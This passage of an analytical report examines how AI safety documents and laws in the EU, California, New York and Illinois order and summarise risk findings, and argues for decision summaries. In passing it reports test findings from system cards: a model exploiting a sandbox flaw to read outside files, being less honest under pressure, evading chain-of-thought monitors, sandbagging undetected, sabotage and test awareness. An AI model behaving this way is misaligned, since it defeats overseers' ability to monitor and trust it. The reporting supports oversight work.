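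The theory predicts that every sender with a secret number above 1 will send a simple report, but more than half of the reports contained more than five numbers. Senders with low secret numbers tended to send complex reports, as one would expect if they wanted to hide those numbers. Over 72% of senders with a 1 or 2 sent at least 15 numbers, while over 72% of those with a 9 or 10 sent five or fewer.

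This worked because receivers guessed too high. When the true number was 1, they overshot by 1.18 on average, or by 0.95 excluding the few who ran out of time and were assigned random guesses. Their average error was 0.24 on one-number reports and 1.28 on 20-number reports. Overall, they earned 30 to 33% less than they would have if senders had behaved as the theory predicts.

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants what the average secret number had been behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers. The average answer was 2.5, lower than the true figure of 3.6. Yet during the game, the same people had guessed 4.2 on average when they saw such reports. They understood that long reports tended to hide bad news, and even overestimated how bad it was, but they did not apply this when making their guesses.

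Jin and colleagues attribute the wrong guesses to naivety and overconfidence. About 13% of participants were naive, meaning they overestimated the numbers behind complex reports even when asked afterwards. About a third of those who took a short arithmetic test overestimated their own score. Someone who is overconfident in their addition will add up a long report to 7 and guess 7, without considering that senders with a 7 seldom write long reports. Jin and colleagues' statistical model of the guesses accounted for receivers' overestimates of middling numbers only when it included overconfidence as well as naivety.

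In the game with complex reports, receivers improved over the 30 rounds, but senders still benefited from hiding low and middling numbers in the second half. Jin, Luca and Martin had run a similar game earlier, in *Is No News Perceived as Bad News?*, in which senders could stay silent. Senders there withheld their less favorable numbers, but repeated feedback moved players toward full disclosure. People seem to find it easier to learn to distrust silence than complexity.

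Fewer than 4% of receivers in the experiment hit the time limit, so most of the errors came from people who had finished. This suggests that a reviewer with enough time to read every page could still make this kind of mistake, which is a separate concern from the one in the reading-time calculation.

### Changes that investors overlook

Company filings offer a test with real money at stake. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, compared the text of US companies' annual and quarterly reports with their earlier reports, using every regular filing from 1995 to 2014. Over that period, the average annual report became roughly six times as long. (General Electric's for 2014 reached 257 pages, still shorter than the Fable 5 card.)

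Cohen and colleagues then calculated the return from buying shares in companies that had barely changed their wording and betting against companies that had changed it a lot. It was 0.34 to 0.58% a month beyond what standard measures of risk would explain, or up to 7% a year. For changes in the section on risk factors, it was over 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year. Share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, but they did move months later, when the bad news reached investors from other sources.

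Baxter International, a medical products company, shows how this happens. In its report for 2008, Baxter wrote that "additional charges" for its Colleague infusion pump were possible. In its report for 2009, filed in February 2010, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". It also mentioned the US Food and Drug Administration 71% more often than the year before. The share price did not react for two months. Then the New York Times reported that the agency was tightening its rules on infusion pumps and, ten days later, that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

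The pattern remains after Cohen and colleagues control for the length of the reports and for changes in length, so the study does not establish that length caused the oversight. Another explanation they offer is that few readers compare the wording, because companies print last year's figures next to this year's but not last year's text. If that is right, shortening the reports would help less than marking what had changed. The same would apply to system cards, since reviewers who have read a previous card will tend to skip whatever looks familiar.

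Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, tried to measure padding in company disclosures. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to summarize about a fifth of the management discussions in US annual reports from 2009 to 2020, and a similar share of the transcripts of companies' calls with analysts. The summaries averaged 25% of the original length for the management discussions and 30% for the calls, yet their tone explained the stock market's reaction considerably better than the tone of the full documents did.

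Kim and colleagues call the share of text that the model cut "bloat". Bloat was higher when companies reported losses, used a negative tone or saw their shares fall. Among the Disney calls they examined, the most bloated came in November 2022, when critics accused the chief executive of playing down poor results. The model cut his mention of his family's visit to Disneyland and kept the streaming losses. Across companies, more bloat was associated with less efficient share prices and a wider gap between what different investors knew.

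These are correlations, and a company in trouble may have more to explain. The measure of tone is also too coarse for a safety reviewer. It counts positive and negative words, so a summary could match market sentiment closely and still omit the one sentence that should stop a release.

### The case for length

The evidence that investors missed information in long reports is also evidence that the reports contained information worth finding. Cohen and colleagues could link Baxter's wording to the later recall because Baxter had put the warning in its report. If the company had filed a short, positive report instead, nobody could have found the warning, in February or later. Meta's single page on frontier risks for Llama 4 was quick to read, but it gave outsiders almost nothing to check.

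Cutting pages does not help by itself, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the developer cuts its 3,000 pages to 300 by discarding nine in ten at random. The decisive page has a 10% chance of surviving, and if it does, the reviewer has an 80% chance of reading it. The reviewer's overall chance of reading the page is therefore 8%, the same as before, and if the page was discarded, nobody else can find it later. A shorter file helps only if whoever cuts it can tell which pages matter and wants to keep them, and the developer may not meet either condition.

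Length does less harm when many people can read the file. If twenty outsiders each read 240 random pages of a public 3,000-page file, the chance that at least one of them reads the decisive page is about 81%. Real readers would overlap more, because most start at the front and stop when they get tired. Still, public cards attract readers with different interests. For example, thezvi picked out the passage on suppressed test awareness deep in the Opus 4.6 card. This benefit depends on publication and often comes after the decision. A confidential file for a regulator may have only a handful of readers.

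Readers also differ in expertise. In *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, Aghamolla and Smith (2022) model a manager who writes for investors of unequal sophistication. They argue that managers sometimes use complexity to obscure and sometimes to inform, and find that complexity does not simply rise or fall with a company's performance. Ten pages of protocol for a weapons test may give a virologist necessary detail but get in the way of an official who would rather skip them. The protocol should stay in the file, but the official should be able to find the result without reading it.

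### Expert teams that can ask questions

The laboratory results may exaggerate how easily a professional reviewer would be fooled. Jin and colleagues studied young people who had a minute to add up numbers for small sums of money. They could not question the sender and did not know who they were playing with. An AI Office team would have weeks, specialist knowledge and a continuing relationship with the developer, and could return to a suspicious passage. If the team caught a developer padding one file, it would read the next with more hostility.

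But other differences suggest that reviewers may do worse than the participants. Jin and colleagues note that overconfidence tends to grow as tasks get harder, and judging whether a model could help to make a weapon is much harder than adding 20 small numbers. The participants also learned after each round how far off they had been, whereas a reviewer who misses a risk may never find out. Expertise did not protect stock analysts, either. Cohen and colleagues found that analysts, even though they can question managers on conference calls, failed to take the changes in wording into account, so they tended to overestimate the earnings of companies that had changed their reports.

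None of these studies tested professional reviewers on AI safety files, so how far the results apply to them is a matter of judgment. The effect seems likely to run in the same direction, but its size could be very different. A government institute could measure it at modest cost by planting a known failure in files of different lengths and giving them to its own teams.

Adding staff solves part of the problem. Ten reviewers with 20 hours each can cover 2,400 of the 3,000 pages, which brings the chance that somebody reads a single decisive page back up to 80%. If the risk shows only when two pages are read together, there is about a 64% chance that the team reads both, but only about a 6% chance that the same person does. The FAA ran into this problem with MCAS. Large teams therefore need someone whose job is to combine what the reviewers find.

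Asking questions is the more promising advantage, because a good question can restore the conditions that the 1981 argument needs. Suppose a reviewer asks the developer of Model M to list every result that exceeded one of its own limits. The truthful answer is one line long, so the reviewer will certainly read it. The developer would risk a penalty by lying, and refusing to answer would look very bad. The reviewer can therefore draw conclusions from silence again, however long the file is. The question has to be broad enough to cover risks that the reviewer has not thought of, and strict enough that "some weaknesses" does not count as an answer. The answer will not cover tests that the developer never ran, so the reviewer should also ask which planned tests the developer skipped.

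## What AI laws require of content, form and redaction

The main AI rules of the EU, California, New York and Illinois specify in some detail what safety documents must contain, but include almost no requirements for how to arrange them. They also differ widely on who may read an unredacted copy. A reviewer can ask a developer for a list of every result that exceeded the developer's own limits, and that list will be short. Lawmakers could require every developer to volunteer it, but none of these rules does.

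### Technical files under the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes one documentation duty for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants, or forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents under nine headings, from a general description of the system to the plan for monitoring it in use. The provider must include test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff, so an inspector can find out who vouched for a result. The third heading covers foreseeable unintended outcomes, and the fifth covers the risk management system.

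Article 11's one rule on form is that the provider must give authorities the information they need in a "clear and comprehensive form". A provider can prove that a file is comprehensive by adding pages, but clarity is a matter of opinion, so a cautious legal department will probably focus on making the file comprehensive. In 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

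For general-purpose models, Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, training data, computing power and energy use, and the Code of Practice supplies a Model Documentation Form for recording such facts. Providers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation methods and results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Annex XI does not rank its items by importance, so a provider could describe a failed safety test and the number of parameters at equal length and still cover the list.

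### The Model Report, measure by measure

The AI Office receives the Annex XI file only on request, but it receives the Model Report automatically. Commitment 7 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, requires signatories to write this report before they place a model on the market. Five measures set out the report's contents.

| Measure | What the Model Report must contain | Also in the interim report? |
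|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's design, training, uses and versions, and the rules it should follow, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything) | No |
| 7.2 | Why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with what safety margin, what would overturn that judgment, and how the company decided to proceed | Yes |
| 7.3 | Risk estimates, evaluation methods and results, safeguards and their limitations, and plans for the next six months | No |
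| 7.4 | Reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason why no outside evaluator took part | No |
| 7.5 | Developments that change the risks of AI more widely, such as a new training technique | Yes |

Measure 7.3 is the most demanding. It requires the developer to provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. Under this measure, the developer of Model M would have to report both the 98% refusal rate and the experts' 24% success rate, but it could put the second figure on page 214 without breaching the Code.

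Commitment 7 sets no page limit and does not require a summary at the front. According to a recital, the level of detail in reporting should be proportionate to the systemic risk. The measures also call for a "high-level" description of the model but a "detailed" justification for accepting its risks, so a report with 50 pages on architecture and two on the reasons for release would put the detail in the wrong place. An official could point this out to the developer, but it would be hard to call it a clear violation.

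Some of the Code's provisions shorten submissions but scatter information. A signatory may refer to reports it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating them, and it may write one Model Report for several models if the risk assessment for one makes no sense without the others. This spares officials from rereading familiar text, as does Anthropic's practice with its system cards and risk reports. But the Code never requires the signatory to restate the complete argument in one place, so officials could end up with fragments, as the FAA did with MCAS.

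Measure 7.6 deals with changes better. Developers must update the report when they have reason to think that events have materially undermined their justification for release, for instance after a serious incident or a change in the model's tools. If the developer changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also give the AI Office an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month. Each update must include a changelog that describes how and why the report changed. If the developer describes the important changes accurately, the changelog should help officials avoid the mistake of the investors in Cohen and colleagues' study, who overlooked changes in wording.

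The AI Office has very little time to read these documents before a model is released. Developers must confirm their framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market and give the Office access within five business days of confirming it, so the Office might have the framework for only a week before launch. The Model Report is due "by the time" the model goes on the market, which can mean the same day. An official who finds a decisive risk in the report will usually be deciding whether to restrict a model already in use.

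### The interim Model Report

A signatory may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case it must provide an interim report without delay, containing only its reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any developments in the wider field (Measure 7.5). In practice, the drafters chose to give the AI Office this information first, at launch, and to let the evaluation results, random samples and external reports follow with the full report.

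The selection has several advantages. An official reads the decision and the argument for it first, rather than having to find them in a file that opens with the model's architecture. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, so the official can check in the first weeks after a release whether any of them has occurred. Because the developer must describe whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision, the official at least learns which evaluators to contact.

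The weakness is that an official has the developer's argument for three weeks before seeing the evidence for it. The developer of Model M could base its justification on the 98% refusal rate, and the AI Office might not see the 24% failure rate until the full report arrived. The rule on safety margins makes this omission harder, because a failure rate of 24% against a limit of 10% leaves no margin to describe. A developer could still avoid the subject by describing at length the margins it had applied to other risks. The interim report would close most of this gap if it also listed results beyond the developer's own limits, which the developer should already know on launch day.

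The drafters may never have meant to rank the information by importance. The Code's stated purpose for the delay is to make it easier to place a model on the market. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only after judging the risks acceptable, so it should have its reasons ready at launch even if the rest of the report is unfinished. That would explain why Measure 7.2 comes first, but it does not explain Measure 7.5, which covers developments such as new architectures and reasoning that is harder for humans to follow. The more likely reason for Measure 7.5 is that the AI Office oversees every advanced model on the market, and one company's discovery could soon make other companies' safeguards out of date.

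### Transparency reports in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have closely related laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with its own law on July 6. Most of that law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers have until 2028 to comply with its framework and audit provisions. All three laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

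California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's rules on documents, requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers ten subjects, from its risk thresholds to the security of unreleased models. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists nearly identical subjects but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. How much this difference matters will depend on how New York's officials apply the wording.

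The transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give seven facts:

- the developer's website;
- a way to contact the developer;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on its use.

Someone could read all seven items without learning that the model was dangerous, so large developers must also add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their framework. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer may therefore leave lesser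 harms out of the summaries.

All three states accept a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Developers therefore don't have to write the same thing twice, and journalists and officials can work from the same document. But this also makes the requirement to provide "summaries" much weaker. California requires a developer to "clearly and conspicuously" publish the report on its website, but doesn't require bad results to be easy to find within the report. On a literal reading, Model M's developer could put its summary of the experts' attacks on page 214 of a 300-page card and still comply.

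The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to provide the four summaries in machine-readable form. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, neither of the other states requires this. The clause that accepts system cards refers to the paragraphs on contents but not to the one on format, so a developer that publishes an ordinary system card in Illinois would still have to make the summaries machine-readable.

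Developers often use models internally before deploying them, and they owe no transparency report until deployment. All three states therefore require large developers to send state officials, but not the public, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default. In California a developer may set another reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York and Illinois the responsible agency must agree to the change. New York and Illinois also exempt the summaries from public-records requests, so developers have less reason to be guarded in what they write. The developer still decides how much of the original assessment to include, and the laws do not require it to attach the full assessment.

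New York and Illinois laws require brevity in one place, the report of a critical safety incident. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The laws don't require such a statement in risk assessments. This may be because an official who has just learned of an accident has to act within hours, but a short and plain statement would also help an official reading a system card on launch day.

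### Forms and offices in New York

New York's Act standardizes very little of what developers disclose about a model's risks, although the legislature wrote in its findings that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary because not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. The Act's one official form is a disclosure statement that every large developer must file and renew every two years. It lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact, but not whether a model has produced a dangerous result.

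The disclosure statement must contain whatever information the responsible office requires, and the office can write rules to implement the Act. It may also consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, including a duty for developers to send it their frameworks. A future rule could therefore prescribe a common layout for risk summaries without new legislation, although a developer might argue in court that a layout is neither a reporting nor a publication requirement. California's section on documents contains no comparable power. It encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices.

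The work falls to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. By November 2026 it had opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17. The state has also launched a $55 million research center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says the center will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. These are encouraging signs that someone will read the documents. So far, though, the measures concern registration and deadlines, and each company still decides how to lay out its risk assessment.

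### The audit report in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check of the documents. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result.

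The Act requires the auditor to state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. So that readers can judge the audit itself, the auditor must disclose who worked on it, how they handled conflicts of interest, what methods they used and what kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

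To do this work, the auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read on the developer's premises and restricting copying and even note-taking. These rules are useful because a leaked description of a successful attack could help criminals. They also make the arrangement of the file more important, because an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to connect a limit in the framework with a failure reported 200 pages into a system card.

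The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act does not require the auditor to write or approve the summary, so a developer might describe a serious deviation in reassuring terms. Anyone could check the summary against the published report, except where the developer has redacted the relevant passage. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

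The auditor checks only whether a company followed the law and its own framework, and the law lets the company choose where to put its results. An auditor could find the 24% on page 214 of Model M's card, confirm that the card contains the required summaries, and correctly report substantial compliance on that point. The auditor would have grounds to object if the company's framework had firmly committed it to holding back any model that exceeded the 10% limit.

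### Who sees the unredacted version

Redaction can be justified, because a full account of how experts got past a model's safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. But permission to redact can also let a developer hide a result that is merely embarrassing. The EU and the American states deal with this problem in nearly opposite ways.

| Reader | EU Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
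|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Summarized framework and Model Report, where needed to assess or limit systemic risk | Redacted framework and transparency report | Redacted framework and transparency report | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit report |
| The regulator | Unredacted framework and Model Report | The public versions and summaries on internal use | The public versions, summaries on internal use and a disclosure statement | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
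| An outside auditor | No right to the Model Report, though outside evaluators get access to the model | No audit duty | No audit duty | Unredacted versions of the published documents |

In the EU, signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions unless national security laws require them. Signatories cannot redact trade secrets, because the Office must keep what it receives confidential. The main exception is for outside evaluators' reports, which the developer need only include as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A developer could therefore use its contract with the evaluator to withhold an unwelcome report, although it would still have to report the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk.

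The public gets much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only summarized versions, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, after removing sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken the safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. Signatories must also keep documentation beyond the Model Report, including detailed descriptions of the architecture and evaluations, for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. They need not keep all supporting records in one place and may compile some only after a request.

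California, New York and Illinois let developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The document rules in California and New York do not give officials a general right to see that information, though officials could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. In Illinois, even officials who request the audit report get it with redactions. Yet the Illinois law also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters must have expected officials to obtain them by some other route.

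Suppose Model M's developer redacts the experts' 12 successes in 50 attempts on grounds of public safety. The case for hiding their methods is strong, but the case for hiding the number is weak, since an attacker learns little from a percentage. In California the developer would have to describe what it removed. If it wrote something like "success rate of expert attacks, removed for public safety", a suspicious reader would infer that the rate was high, which restores part of the full-disclosure argument. But the developer could write "technical test details removed" instead, and few readers would suspect anything, whereas the AI Office would see the number itself.

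In the EU, a small team gets the whole file, while the many outsiders who might notice a strange result may get only a summary. In the American states, anyone can read the file, but the developer may have removed an important passage. Illinois also lets an auditor see everything, under conditions that limit how much the auditor can remember and pass on. Combining the EU's rule for regulators with the states' rule for the public would add little work for developers, since many of them already publish system cards.

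### The freedom to arrange the file

The rules are specific about what a document must contain, but they set very few requirements for its order, its length or how prominently it presents its worst findings.

| Document | Content the rules fix | Order | Length | Prominence of bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk technical file (EU) | Nine headings in Annex IV | Free | Free | Free, though the information must be clear |
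| General-purpose technical file (EU) | Items in Annex XI | Free | Free | Free |
| Model Report (EU Code) | Measures 7.1 to 7.5 | Free, but 7.2 and 7.5 come first if the rest is late | Free, with detail proportionate to risk | Free |
| Framework (three states) | Ten subjects | Free | Free, but "in detail" in New York | Free inside the document |
| Transparency report (three states) | Seven facts and, for large developers, four summaries | Free | No limit on the summaries | Free inside a system card |
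| Audit report (Illinois) | Seven items | Free | Free | Free, with a separate summary for the public |
| Incident report (New York, Illinois) | Date, reasons and what happened | Free | "Short and plain" | Little to hide it behind |

Defenders of this freedom point to how fast the field changes. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that responding too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed. They describe the law as relying on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence. The growth of the alignment assessment in Anthropic's cards supports their worry about entrenchment, since a compulsory layout drawn up in early 2025 might have left far too little room for it. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended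 reviewing it about every two years, so a poor layout could have stayed in force through several generations of models.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the state laws as a growing patchwork. If each state prescribed its own order of contents, a developer would have to produce several versions of the same system card, and a reviewer would have to check whether they differed in substance. The states have so far avoided this by accepting an ordinary system card.

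The argument against this freedom is that outsiders have few ways to check how developers use it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want government bodies to verify what companies claim, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as a question California still has to settle. One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives the internal-use summaries, and another has joined Anthropic. New York's bill originally required outside auditors to verify compliance, and California's policy working group recommended third-party audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither state's final law included them. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements, but it would take some argument to show that a card is misleading because a true figure appears on page 214.

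Rapid change in the field is a strong reason not to fix in law what developers must test, but a much weaker reason not to fix where they report a failure. A rule could require any result beyond the developer's own limit to appear on the first page. It would not go out of date when new tests replaced old ones, because it would apply to whatever limits the developer had set. Its main drawback is that developers would have a reason to set loose limits, or to word them too vaguely to be exceeded. The Code offers some protection, since its signatories must define measurable risk tiers for the most serious risks, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The state laws require only that developers describe their thresholds, so the rule's effect there would depend on the thresholds developers chose to write down.

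## Summaries at the front of a long file

A decision summary is a short front section that states the decision the developer is asking for, the risks that could change it, the evidence on each risk, and the page where a reviewer can find that evidence. A rule that put a developer's worst results on the first page would not specify what else to include there. Most long AI safety documents now open with some kind of summary, but developers seldom write it for someone who has to make a decision.

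Other kinds of opening can look like a summary. An abstract describes what a document covers, a press summary tells customers and journalists what is good about the product, and a table of contents lists where a result is but not what it is. The developer of Model M set a limit of 10% on successful expert attacks and measured 24%. It could write any of these openings without disclosing that the model exceeded the limit.

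| Opening | What the developer of Model M might write |
|---|---|
| Abstract | "We tested the model's safeguards, including against expert attackers." |
| Press summary | "Model M refuses 98% of harmful prompts." |
| List of contents | "7.3 Expert attacks on safeguards, p. 214" |
| Decision summary | "Experts got past the safeguards in 12 of 50 attempts (24%). Our limit is 10%. See p. 214." |

All four entries are accurate, but only the last gives a busy reviewer a reason to turn to page 214.

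Anthropic published two summaries of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and only one covers how the model compared with others at refusing malicious requests. The safety paragraph near the top of *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) first reports that the model had the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. Its only reservation is that Anthropic's alignment testing "still has limits". The executive summary of the system card adds that Opus 5.5, working as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. A reviewer of a coding agent needs that result but would not expect it after reading the announcement's safety paragraph.

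### Layers and page references

One page cannot hold the evidence for a release, so a decision summary needs more detailed sections after it. The first page gives the decision and the risks, the next few pages give the reasons, and the full record comes last. References link each claim on the first page to the reasons for it, and each reason to the test that supports it.

The reviewer in the earlier calculation has 20 hours and spends five minutes on a page, so reading the front page, five pages of reasons and eight pages of evidence would take an hour and ten minutes. The reviewer would have time for 226 more pages and should choose them without the developer's help, since page references lead only to what the developer wanted to point out.

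Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes fairly close to this arrangement. The executive summary is on page 9, the core argument is on page 25, and each of the argument's eight claims has its own section. A reader who doubts that the models lack strong covert capabilities can go straight to page 27. The limitations, including the possibility that models notice tests more often than Anthropic believes, start on page 67, so a summary meant to inform a decision would have to state the important ones earlier.

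People tend to lose qualifications when they shorten a document, as may have happened with the briefing on Columbia's wing. A summary can also contradict the full text, as the summary in the Fable 5 card contradicted the chapter on alignment risk until Anthropic corrected it. The summary had overstated the risk, so the mistake probably did little harm, but understating it could have misled anyone who read only the summary.

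### How current documents open

The openings of Anthropic's cards have become much more informative during 2026. The abstract of the February card for Opus 4.6 mostly listed what Anthropic had tested, and the April card for Mythos Preview (Anthropic's most capable model at the time) still opened with an abstract. Anthropic had begun switching to executive summaries by May 28, when it opened the Opus 4.8 card with one and stated the overall conclusion that the model did not advance the frontier of capability beyond its strongest model.

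The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, opens with a four-page executive summary that contains a good deal of bad news. The table lists some of that news with the starting page of the relevant section, taken from the card's list of contents.

| What Anthropic reports in the summary | Page in summary | Detail starts on |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is now low, no longer very low | 2 | 42 |
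| A version without safeguards scored in the range tied to a threshold for harmful manipulation | 3 | 79 |
| An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and read files outside it | 4 | 96 |
| The model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models | 4 | 122 |
| The model may be harder to monitor | 4 | 131 |

Anthropic gives no page references in the summary, although it could add nearly all of them from the list of contents that follows. A larger problem is that the summary goes through the card subject by subject, which puts the manipulation result after two favorable findings on agents. Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and used simulated people as its targets. Those may be good reasons for discounting the score, but a reviewer would still want the summary to put any result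 that reaches one of the developer's own thresholds near the top, along with the reasons for discounting it. The paragraph on model welfare is about as long as the one that covers weapons, AI research and misalignment together.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists seven numbered points, which the company introduces as the most important things to know about the safety of the launch. Two contain unfavorable findings. Point 1 is that Astra reached the Critical level for cyberattack capability, so it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Point 5 is that Astra has become harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The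 other five points describe improvements or safeguards.

This opening is better for a reviewer than a summary by subject, since the most serious finding comes first and the headline of point 5 states the decline plainly. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, written in the week of the launch, called these two disclosures "the more consequential details". By contrast, the computer-use finding in the Opus 4.6 card made headlines only when Anthropic repeated it in a separate report.

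The overview's wording is weaker than its order. OpenAI uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times in the seven points, twice as often as the engineers did on the foam slide, and gives only one measured comparison, that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor. It calls Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads, but gives the figures only in the full card. There, OpenAI reports that the model's success rate against such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. Without such figures, a reader of the overview can't tell which of the "significant" changes are large and which are small. The omission looks more like habit than concealment, since the prompt injection result would have helped OpenAI's case.

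The system card opens with the same seven points as the separate page dated September 3, but point 3 has an extra sentence. It refers readers to the alignment section for, among other things, "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness". OpenAI probably added the sentence when it revised the alignment section on September 9. Anyone who read only the separate page would have missed this reason to trust the alignment results less.

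### Choosing the reader first

A summary by subject suits a document with many kinds of readers, which may be why Anthropic uses one. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, takes a different approach in its draft Disclosure Recommendations of 2026. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) explains the reasoning behind them. Wallace works for the organization and Allison-Hope consults for it, so they are not independent of the proposal. The draft covers financial, sustainability and other public company reports. It was not designed for system cards, but the reasoning carries over fairly well.

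A company should first ask who will read a report and what they will use it to decide. Investors allocate money, governments make and enforce rules, civil society groups press for people's rights, and AI researchers plan safety work. Allison-Hope and Wallace doubt that one report can satisfy all of them. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or customer but are unlikely to mean much to a policymaker. They also observe that companies often describe their programs and practices, while readers more often need to know what the real risks are, where they are concentrated and who is responsible for them.

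They then ask companies to focus on material information, using a definition from formal reporting that is wider than the one in *TSC*. Information is material if omitting, misstating or "obscuring" it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. Under this definition, a developer that put a decisive result on page 214 could not defend itself just by showing that the result was in the file.

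However, separate reports for separate readers would scatter the information again. A developer could instead keep one full record and put a different first page in front of it for each decision. Each extra front page can fall out of date, so the developer should draw all of them from the same figures.

### Summaries in finance, medicine and auditing

American companies' annual reports have a section called risk factors, which lists the risks of investing in the company. In *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), the Securities and Exchange Commission required a company whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report. The summary must list the principal factors that make the investment risky in short bulleted or numbered statements. The Commission estimated that the threshold would affect about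 40% of companies.

The rule requires a summary only when the section is long, so a company can avoid writing one by keeping the section short. It also lets the company decide which risks are "principal", and it does not require figures, an order of importance or page references. A company could comply with two pages of familiar warnings about competition and the economy. Cohen and colleagues' study of changed wording suggests that it would be useful to add a line on which risks are new since last year.

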